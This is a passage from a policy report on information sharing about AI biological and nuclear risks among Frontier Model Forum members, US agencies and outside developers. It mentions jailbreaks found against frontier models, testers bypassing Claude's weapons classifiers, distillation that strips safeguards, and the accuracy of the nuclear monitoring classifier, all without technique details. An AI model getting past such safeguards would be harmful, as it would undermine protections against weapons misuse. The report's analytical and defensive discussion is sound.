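The channel has drawn the most press attention for its use against model copying, which has little to do with biology. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 6 April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a think-tank brief published two days later, described the effort as a response to industrial espionage and said the companies would also report attempts publicly.

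Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses "adversarial" to mean copying by malicious actors, often through covert access and in breach of the developer's terms of use.

Distillation attacks raise a serious safety concern because, as Meserole warned Congress, the student model can pick up the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The Forum lists scientific reasoning among the common targets and notes that copying it may affect fields relevant to CBRN weapons. The attacks also raise a national security concern. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the policy institute IAPS that argues for government intervention, cites clear evidence that Chinese companies are trying to distil leading models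 into competing ones, including some with possible military uses. It concludes that the industry's own defences are necessary but not sufficient.

The commercial motive is equally clear. According to Bloomberg Law, the companies are looking for distillation that violates their terms of service. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described distillation by researchers as largely accepted as long as they are not trying to build commercial competitors. That condition protects revenue but doesn't separate safe copies from dangerous ones.

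Two imaginary cases show the difference between breaking a developer's terms of service and creating biological risk. In one, a start-up distils a leading model without permission, gives the copy excellent biology safeguards and sells it at half the price. In the other, an academic distils the same model with permission, sells nothing and posts the weights online without safeguards. Someone concerned only with biological risk would worry much more about the academic, but it is the start-up that breaks the terms of service.

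The channel therefore serves both the public's interests and the members' commercial ones. The commercial use seems to fit the agreement, since the "threats" category covers unauthorised access to models and the permitted uses include detecting it. The commercial benefit may even help the channel last, because companies tend to keep up arrangements that protect their income. But it also means the members' interests can differ from the public's when the members decide whom to let in.

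It also puts some outside developers in an awkward position, because members may be exchanging information about them. If one member mistakenly identified a start-up as a distiller and told the others, the start-up could lose access to several leading models without ever seeing the evidence. No such case is publicly known. The antitrust risk would be greater if members agreed to cut off a customer than if each reviewed the evidence and decided independently, which may be one reason Meserole singled out this subject for guidance.

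### The promised pilot with non-members

In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to pilot voluntary information sharing with companies outside the Forum, "starting with other frontier AI companies". In May it was still working on this, and it described the sharing up to then as a pilot among its own members. In June Meserole mentioned only members as parties to the agreement. The September list of publications includes no announcement of a pilot with outsiders, and the Forum's page on information sharing doesn't mention one.

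The pilot had probably not begun by early December 2026, ten months after the Forum announced it. The Forum announced the original agreement the same month members signed it, and it would have good reason to publicise the first outside participant. A confidential trial could still be under way without public notice.

If the pilot goes ahead, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are obvious candidates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that both signed a voluntary White House accord on AI in September, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The six signatories have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the year. A small developer whose best model is a year and a half behind would gain nothing from a pilot limited to frontier companies.

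## What the Forum publishes about biological risk and what it holds back

Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum can still read what the Forum and its members publish. In March 2025, the month its members signed their information-sharing agreement, the Forum proposed a scheme for deciding which parts of a biological evaluation should be made public. The Forum developed it from expert discussions it held. The scheme is voluntary, even for members, and a university or an independent evaluator could follow it just as easily.

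### The three tiers

In the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), Tier 1 is for the public, Tier 2 is for trusted networks and Tier 3 is private.

| Tier | Who may see it | Entries with a fixed tier | Entries whose tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific domain, outline of the method, full method for public benchmarks, profile of participants, results on public benchmarks, limitations | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings in outline |
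| 2: Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | In-depth methods | Fully specified threat models, detailed analysis of results, model enhancements |
| 3: Private | Those responsible for making the model safe, such as its developer and sometimes government agencies | Training data, private datasets | Specific weaknesses |

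"Model enhancements" are changes testers make to get the best performance out of a model, such as extra training or access to tools.

By default, evaluators should share information more widely only if they are highly confident that doing so will not create a hazard.

The right tier for eight of the eighteen entries depends on what the evaluators find. They should normally name the models they tested, because other researchers need the names to repeat the work. But if one model is unusually good at producing harmful material and has poor safeguards, a malicious reader could learn from its name which model to use. Example tasks can be public if they are harmless, but those containing hazardous information belong in Tier 2 or 3. The main findings are public unless they confirm a new threat or reveal an unfixed weakness.

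An evaluator may also share a specific weakness more widely once the developer has patched it, or after a set period (the Forum gives 12 months as an example). SecureBio did roughly this with the flaw it found in GPT-6.2, telling OpenAI first and the public after the fix. The fact that some model has a weakness, without the model's name or the method, can go to Tier 2 immediately.

These rules fit open-weight models poorly, because a patch can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. A flaw published after 12 months would therefore still be exploitable in those copies. The Forum is also inconsistent about naming models that are already available. In one passage it recommends naming them, despite some added risk, so that outside security experts can help. In another it advises against publishing the name of any model with a flaw that could significantly increase biological risk.

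### One evaluation, sorted into tiers

In this invented example, a company tests a new model on 200 questions about why ordinary laboratory experiments fail. The table shows what an outside developer would see if the company followed the scheme.

| Part | Invented content | Tier | What an outside developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can the model diagnose failed experiments better than working biologists? | 1 | All of it |
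| Method | 200 written questions, with ten biologists for comparison | 1 for the outline, 2 for the details | The outline |
| Example task | "Our bread yeast stopped growing after we moved the incubator. What should we check first?" | 1, because it is harmless | All of it |
| Score | The model got 62% right and the biologists 45% | 1 | Both figures |
| Enhancements | 300 hours spent on getting the best out of the model | 2, though the hours could be public | Perhaps the number of hours |
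| Threat model | Who might misuse this skill, and at which step it would matter to them | 2 | At most a general description |
| Dataset | The other 199 questions and the marking guide | 3 | Nothing |
| Weakness found | With safeguards on, the model answers 6 questions it should refuse, all for the same reason | 3 until fixed | Nothing at first, perhaps a summary later |

The outside developer learns that a model at about this level can outperform biologists at a practical skill, so the developer should test its own model for that skill. It has to write its own questions, and without the threat model it may choose the wrong ones. It also doesn't learn why the safeguards failed, although its own may fail for the same reason.

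When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish only high-level information, such as the overall level of risk. As a direct result of this precautionary default, outsiders get the least detail about the evaluations that matter most.

### Who counts as trusted?

The Frontier Model Forum lists "other AI model developers" among the possible Tier 2 recipients. As written, this is broader than the information-sharing agreement, whose only parties are members. The wording is not restricted to members or even to companies with frontier models, so Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI would both qualify.

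But the recipients must belong to a "trusted network", and the Forum gives no criteria for trust and names nobody to whom a developer could apply. In practice, whoever ran the evaluation decides who qualifies. An evaluator who has worked with Google's safety team for years and has never met anyone from a small start-up will probably send the details only to Google, without meaning to exclude anyone.

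Tier 3, the most restricted tier, has an exception that matters even more to outsiders. The main text reserves private datasets for model developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them to make a decision. In a footnote, the Forum adds that evaluators, including those inside AI companies, may consider sharing their own test sets through trusted networks, and it names itself as the example. A Tier 3 dataset can therefore reach a company's direct competitors if they belong to the Forum. Members have since used the 2025 agreement to develop shared datasets on biology prompts. Evaluators could use another network, but the Forum doesn't name one, and outside developers are not part of the Forum's own.

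Tier 3 includes "private or proprietary" datasets regardless of the result, so a dataset doesn't have to be dangerous to be placed there. Tier 2 similarly includes both methods that are too sensitive to publish and methods that a company regards as its property. Keeping a set of questions from a start-up protects the public if the questions would help someone make a weapon, but it protects an investment if they are harmless and cost $300,000 to write. Protecting an investment is also legitimate, but it has nothing to do with biosecurity, and an outsider can't tell from the tier which reason applies.

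A scheme like this needs a working procedure for deciding who can receive the restricted material. Without one, the only options left tend to be publication and secrecy, as an earlier dispute in biology shows. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two journals leave the experimental details out of studies on the transmission of bird flu. The government began working on a way to give the full versions to people with a legitimate need for them. No such system was running by March 2012, when the board changed its mind, partly for other reasons, and supported full publication of revised papers.

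### The case for holding back

*Information Hazards*, a 2011 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets out the concept of an information hazard and distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that can be dangerous even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that was already available but that few malicious people had thought about.

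The attention hazard is the least obvious type, and it explains some of the Forum's more cautious advice, such as letting evaluators hide which branch of biology they tested. There is a precedent for it. In a 1999 memo that a reporter later recovered from a computer in Kabul, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. According to the Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page, it publishes material on AI and biological threats only after domain experts have reviewed it, because of information and attention hazards.

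The argument for a precautionary default depends on two asymmetries. An evaluator can publish withheld information later but can't make published information secret again. Sharing too little usually leads to duplicated work or a weaker safeguard, while sharing too much could, in the worst case, cause a pandemic.

A common rule also protects against one company's misjudgement. Suppose five companies independently make the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is about 41%. Bostrom and two colleagues named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If all five follow the same cautious default, one company's optimism is no longer enough to get the finding published.

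Some information is withheld to keep tests valid, not because it is dangerous or proprietary. Gray Swan publishes scores for models' biological safeguards on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* site but withholds the test items, because a model trained on them can score well without being any safer.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy makes it harder for others to check a result. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that outside safety evaluations were often opaque. The UK's AI Safety Institute, for example, had reported results for five language models without naming them. Independent evaluators had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but other researchers could not corroborate their findings. Kaiyom and colleagues responded with a standard set of public tests for risks such as fraud, harassment and violence. Publishing such tests carries less risk than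 publishing virology tests, whose questions can themselves be dangerous.

A defender of the tiers can reply that Tier 1 already includes a study's limitations, an outline of its method and full results on public benchmarks, and that trusted experts can check the rest. This is a fair answer if the experts are independent, but a much weaker one if the company that wants to release the model also picks them.

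Secrecy can also hide weak evidence. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers made little effort to bring it out. Many experts therefore want evaluators to publish how they enhanced a model before testing it. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges this but puts these details in Tier 2 because it found too little agreement to publish them. As a compromise, it suggests that evaluators could publish the amount of effort, such as the number of hours. This seems clearly right, because a low score means much less after 4 hours of work than after 400, and the number of hours is of almost no use to an attacker.

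When a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous, some experts argue for more openness about every part of the evaluation. They reason that there is less to hide if the model lacks the ability, and that outsiders need to be able to review the claim. Outside review also matters because the developer usually wants to release the model. However, a test question about dangerous work may be hazardous to publish even if the model gets it wrong.

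Anthropic's decision in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was below its CB-2 threshold is a claim of this kind. As Mowshowitz complained, Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed that threshold. Publishing the score would probably not help anyone build a weapon, so information hazards are a weak reason to leave it out.

The objection most relevant to exclusion is that secrecy leaves defenders uninformed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that laboratories need outsiders' help to find flaws in safeguards at scale, and must give them effective ways to report what they find. One of its writers had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two of four frontier models. If independent researchers can find this many flaws, capable attackers probably can too. Secrecy may then keep information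 from many of the people who would have fixed the problem.

The usual argument against publication is that it gives everyone access to a flaw that only skilled people could find. That is a good reason not to post a working jailbreak online, but a much weaker reason not to privately warn another company's safety team. The risk of a leak then depends on how carefully that company handles secrets, and Forum membership is only a rough measure of that.

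The precautionary default makes this problem worse because evaluators need high confidence to share more widely but no evidence to keep sharing narrowly. If nobody studies whether a vetted start-up could handle Tier 2 material safely, the doubt and the restriction both remain. A rule that protects dangerous details well can therefore also preserve a list of insiders that nobody deliberately chose. The Forum could publish a definition of "trusted" without revealing anything hazardous.

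### What anyone can read

By October 2025, four of the twelve issue briefs on the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications were about biology, including the brief on reporting tiers. A fifth biology brief followed in July 2026.

The earliest, from December 2024, is a taxonomy of biological evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum divides them by method into benchmarks (repeatable sets of questions or tasks), red-teaming exercises, and controlled studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't, as the 2026 trial with 153 novices did. It also divides them by subject: general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous biological knowledge, and the ability to carry out processes automatically. The brief ends with a list of 18 public sources, some of which mention an evaluation without describing it in depth. A small developer could use the brief as a checklist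 for a testing plan.

The Frontier Model Forum's second brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (May 2025), helps a developer decide what the test results should trigger. It reports that all six members had adopted versions of the same core threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. Crossing it should lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards, but does not mean that an attack has become likely, because an attacker would also need materials and a laboratory.

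In their versions, the members differed in whom they were worried about and what they compared the model with. The table summarises these versions as of May 2025; Anthropic now uses its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds.

| Member | Whom the model would have to help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A non-expert, reliably | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic scientific or technical background, funding and up to a year | Online resources from 2023 |
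| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | No baseline in the brief |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Publicly available research or tools |
| Microsoft | Someone with a technical education (High) or little skill (Critical) | No baseline in the brief |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

The choice of baseline matters a great deal for open-weight models. If developers compare each new model with what is publicly available at the time, a powerful open-weight release raises the baseline for later models. The next model may then seem to add little, even though it is more capable in absolute terms. A fixed baseline year such as 2021 avoids this problem but becomes less informative about the extra risk from any single release. The Forum left open which baseline developers should use.

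It also did not define "significant" help or specify what combination of evidence is enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It recommended using several evaluations instead of one. Members probably had no agreed standard in May 2025, rather than one they were keeping to themselves. Outside developers did lack other companies' experience of making these judgements, which is useful.

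The third brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), covers five groups of safeguards: limiting what a model knows, shaping how it responds, detecting misuse, controlling access, and helping organisations outside AI to defend themselves. For each technique, the Forum lists the main limitations and indicates whether all, some or none of its members include it in their safety frameworks. Only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appear in all six frameworks.

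Open-weight developers can make little use of the monitoring and access controls on this list. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data and train the model to refuse, although the Forum warns that refusal training may be less robust in open-weight models. The Forum deliberately left out of the brief ways to protect safeguards from attack, such as preventing jailbreaks. Members do exchange private warnings on this subject.

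In the same brief, the Forum warns that members' safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without any. It sensibly concludes that society needs protections outside the AI industry, such as synthetic DNA companies checking their orders and customers. The warning also supports wider sharing, because it gives members a selfish reason to help outsiders build good safeguards. A refusal by one company's model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another.

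Two longer technical reports go beyond biology. One (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the safeguards that members use or are researching against CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks, and the known limitations of those safeguards. The other covers how to assess dangerous capabilities. It draws mainly on members' practices, but the Forum intends it to be useful across the field.

The Frontier Model Forum's newest biology brief, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), covers AI agents that can operate specialised biological software. The two broad risks the Forum identifies are that agents could let beginners use tools that previously required training and let experts do work that was impractical before. It recommends testing models and biological tools together, because testing either alone may miss what they can do in combination. It also recommends monitoring an agent's tool use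 as well as its conversations, and warns that safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough.

In this brief, the Forum singles out open-weight models as a reason for greater concern because other people can modify them and connect them to tools. It also says that no organisation can manage these risks alone, and calls for stronger information sharing among AI developers, makers of biological tools, governments, researchers and civil society. That group includes developers outside the Forum, but the brief does not offer them a channel for sharing information.

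The five briefs together describe what kinds of tests to run and which safeguards to consider. They contain no datasets, classifiers or labelled examples, so a reader would still have to find or write the tests and build the filters.

### Grading jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a public framework for cyber threats that rates the severity of jailbreaks, and it is now taking comments on the proposal. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, which security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. The rating depends on how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how wide a range of tasks it affects and how easy it is to use. A jailbreak that only helps experts get a slightly better answer to one obscure question should rank far below one that anyone can use across a whole field.

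Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale in July, when it made Fable 5 available again. According to IT Brief New Zealand, that version ran from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and used four measures. AI Frontiers recounts that the US government had shut down access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak limited to a narrow cyber task. Without a common scale for ranking jailbreaks, a company and a government can disagree about whether the same flaw is an emergency.

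The Forum has not published an equivalent scale for biology, where one could help with the reporting tiers. At present, an evaluator who finds a weakness has to choose between describing it and saying almost nothing. With a common scale, the evaluator could tell every developer that a serious flaw of a certain grade exists and share the details only with those who can show they need them, though someone would still have to decide which developers qualify.

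## How government weapons knowledge reaches AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum's members can warn one another only about what they know, and none of them runs a nuclear weapons laboratory. US law also treats most information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. A company therefore needs the government's help to test a model for nuclear secrets. In biology, a company with enough money can hire experts and write its own tests, because much of the knowledge that worries safety teams is in published journals.

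US agencies have given AI companies expert help through a joint nuclear project with Anthropic and through CAISI's testing agreements with five developers. The White House has also had an unpublished framework for reviewing models before release since August 2026.

### How the nuclear classifier came about

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, began assessing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios reported on the tests that November in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a month after President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

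Anthropic described the rest of the project in August 2025. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of risk indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see, so the company could learn what to look for without learning all the secrets behind the list.

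Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. The NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the two organizations tested the classifier on invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of test cases from the NNSA's example prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the classifier's scores against the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the cycle.

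### What the test results imply

In preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

The classifier's only errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 would have been harmful and 81 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

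The classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts, but by the usual statistical standard, a test of that size can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7%. A classifier that flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on a random sample of 81 about one time in twenty. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%.

Even a low false-positive rate matters when harmful conversations are rare. Suppose the classifier processes a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It should catch about 95 of them. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise at different false-positive rates, all of which are consistent with the test.

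| False-positive rate | False alarms | Flagged conversations that are really harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | About 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 1 in 2 |

Anthropic would have needed to test about 30,000 harmless prompts without a mistake to show that the error rate was below 0.01%. The true rate across all of Claude's traffic is probably far below 3.7%, because the harmless test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, where mistakes are more likely, and most people ask about other subjects.

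When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real conversations, it flagged some harmless ones about nuclear weapons while events in the Middle East were in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers were deliberately writing worrying prompts, and a real attacker would probably try to be less obvious.

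A smaller developer that obtained the classifier would also need something like the second tool. Without it, staff would have to read the flagged conversations themselves. Reviewing 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each would take one person about two working weeks.

### Heidy Khlaaf's objection

Some experts doubt that the classifier protects anything. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, Khlaaf calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so Claude can't reveal nuclear secrets if that data didn't include them.

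Anthropic justifies the project by saying that as models become more capable, it has to keep monitoring whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. This seems a reasonable answer to part of the objection, because a model that reasons well might work out from public physics something that no document in its training data contains. The classifier also responds to a user's apparent intent, and someone who keeps asking for help with a weapon is worth noticing even if the model has no secret information it could provide.

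But Khlaaf's argument is a reason to think that a typical outside developer loses less by not having the tool. If a start-up's model has seen no secrets and reasons less well than Claude, a nuclear classifier has less to prevent. The results also don't measure how much harm Claude could do without the classifier, because Anthropic and the NNSA tested only whether the classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

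### Who may have it

Anthropic has described its offer to other companies in several ways. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, it said it would share its "approach" with the Frontier Model Forum and hoped the partnership would become a blueprint that "any AI developer" could use to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. In its longer technical account, it said it was making "these resources" available so that "other leading AI companies" could do the same. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

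The differences matter to a small developer such as the Allen Institute for AI, which "any AI developer" would include but "leading AI companies" might not. An approach may be only a description of how the two sides worked together, which Anthropic has largely published already. The valuable parts are the list of indicators, the test prompts and the classifier itself, and it is unclear whether Anthropic offered any of them. Anthropic probably could not share the list without the NNSA's permission.

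Even on the most generous reading, a developer would build its safeguard "in partnership with NNSA". Anthropic's partnership took more than a year, and the company did not name an office at the agency where a start-up could apply. The NNSA would have to decide how many such partnerships it could manage, and it might naturally start with the companies that have the most users.

There is no public sign that any other company has adopted the classifier or built one from the same list. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum linked to Anthropic's description of the classifier as an example of a possible safeguard, but did not mention a member using it. Members may have adopted it privately, since a company gains little by announcing which conversations it monitors.

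The classifier is still a better example of how non-members might be excluded than most of what the Forum is known to handle. It is a finished detection tool that draws on expertise no specialist firm can sell, and Anthropic chose to share it through the Forum. An outside developer could use the classifier with a model it hosts, but not with copies that others have downloaded.

### Nuclear secrecy also affects Forum members

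The Frontier Model Forum has found that its members lack much of the nuclear information they would like. In 2025 it funded a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation, that brought AI developers together with nuclear security experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), which drew on these discussions, says that the AI community has paid less attention to nuclear weapons than to biological ones, possibly because people thought they could make little progress without classified information.

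The organisers avoided much of this problem by leaving out weapon design and concentrating on protecting nuclear materials from theft and nuclear sites from sabotage. The experts also thought these protections mattered most, because a would-be attacker's main difficulty is getting nuclear material.

Secrecy was a problem even with this narrower scope. The Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Research Update* of 30 January 2026 that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and expected threats is sensitive or classified. It called this a significant barrier for AI developers. Without realistic information, they find it hard to work out how a model might contribute to harm, design good tests for that risk, or decide what result should count as dangerous.

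Six very large companies could not get the information they wanted, even with help from a trade body and a panel of nuclear experts. A developer outside the Forum is probably not much worse off on this subject than most members, and joining would not give its staff security clearances. Anthropic is a partial exception among members because of its work with the NNSA.

The Forum may do more work on threat models with governments and civil society groups. It may also design tests of nuclear-related abilities that use no sensitive or classified information. Such tests could be especially useful to outsiders, who have fewer ways to get government help. The Forum would have one less reason to keep these tests private, since they would contain nothing sensitive, but it is unclear whether it will publish them.

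The Forum also raised the possibility that AI companies are not always the right ones to act. Nuclear organisations could strengthen their own information security, for instance by limiting publicly available sensitive material about their sites. This would work equally well whether an attacker used Claude, a start-up's model or an open-weight model on a home computer. It would also require nothing from AI developers, who could not judge for themselves which public documents revealed too much.

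### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI's agreements cover a wider range of risks than the NNSA project. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, reached the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

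A company can get an agreement without belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. xAI has one but is not a member. Amazon and Meta are members, but neither appears in the 2024 or 2026 announcement.

Much of the information passes from the companies to the government. The companies give CAISI access to models before release, and often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards to let testers see what the models can do. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of still unreleased models.

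It is harder to establish what biological information the companies get in return, because the agreements are not public and NIST's two announcements about them don't mention biology. In 2024, NIST said the institute planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its UK counterpart. In 2026, it said the agreements supported information-sharing and voluntary product improvements. Government experts also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. When the government set up the taskforce in 2024, its remit included chemical and biological security.

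In September 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that testers from CAISI and the UK institute had found ways past the classifiers that guard Claude against questions about weapons, and that it had redesigned part of its defences as a result. This feedback was about a weakness in one company's safeguards, and if most feedback is like this, other developers would gain only a little from reading it. Developers benefit more from having skilled government testers attack their models before the public can.

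An outside developer can get some of that service by paying a specialist such as SecureBio to test its model on biology. It can't buy tests that depend on classified knowledge, which the 2026 agreements allow for. Even a company with an agreement may learn only part of such a test's result. Officials could tell its staff that a model had produced something it should not have, but might be unable to tell anyone without a clearance why it was sensitive.

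The announcements do not explain how a company can get an agreement or whether CAISI has turned anyone down. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes CAISI as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research. With so few staff, CAISI would probably give low priority to a start-up whose best model is a year behind.

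The end of publication may hurt outsiders more than the lack of an agreement. In November 2024 the US and UK institutes published the results of joint tests on an Anthropic model, including tests of its biological abilities. Any developer could read how government testers had approached these tests and copy the parts that suited its own model. If CAISI publishes nothing, only the company whose model it tested, and anyone that company chooses to tell, can learn from the work.

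CAISI's independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. There is no public evidence that politics has affected which companies get tests or feedback, but outsiders would struggle to tell without published criteria.

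CAISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement because it can download the weights. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek this way and published the results. But such a test comes too late for the developer, because the weights are already public.

Some open-weight companies have close ties to the government. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Reflection AI, an American open-weight developer, will supply models to the US national laboratories for a research programme of the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) lists Reflection among seven firms whose models the Pentagon may use on classified systems. These deals are for using Reflection's models, and nothing public suggests they give the company information about weapons risks.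 They show that a company can release open weights and still do sensitive government work. A firm with contacts at the national laboratories can also ask for help more easily than one without them.

### The unpublished White House framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to write a framework under which developers could voluntarily submit their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The order states that this is not a mandatory licensing requirement. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026), the administration had earlier considered a compulsory 90-day review.

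Ten days later the government used power it already had without the framework to restrict access to AI models. According to a letter from five senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The two sides negotiated in private for 18 days. The department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI meanwhile limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

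The senators wrote on 3 August to ask for a public account of the standards, the officials in charge and the ways a company could appeal. The next day, officials presented the framework to selected companies at the White House and told them that the administration would not publish it.

#### Who saw it

Press accounts differ on who attended the 4 August meeting. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Semafor wrote that officials had briefed a "handful" of technology firms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) added Google and quoted a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. A month later, *Left-right coalition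 seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations.

All four accounts rely at least partly on unnamed sources. They may conflict less than they seem to. Some smaller companies may have attended one meeting that day but missed the discussion of the framework, or "smaller" may only mean smaller than Microsoft. "Open-source companies" can't mean every company that releases open weights, since Meta and Nvidia both do and both attended. It seems likely that only a few smaller firms saw anything.

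The group of companies close to the government differs slightly from the Forum's membership. The table summarizes public information about the largest companies.

| Company | Forum member | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 | Named at the August meeting | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
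| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column refers to the voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices. Unlike the framework, the accord is public. President Trump published it on 29 September, the day company representatives visited the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

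Nvidia and xAI have reached the government without being Forum members, so membership is not the only way in. It does not guarantee a place either, since Amazon is a member but is missing from the last three columns, although the news reports did not list everyone at the meeting. Every company in the table is large, and it would be difficult to add a small one.

#### What is in it

Most of the public information comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers a model if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, so no single agency would be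 in charge. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them once released.

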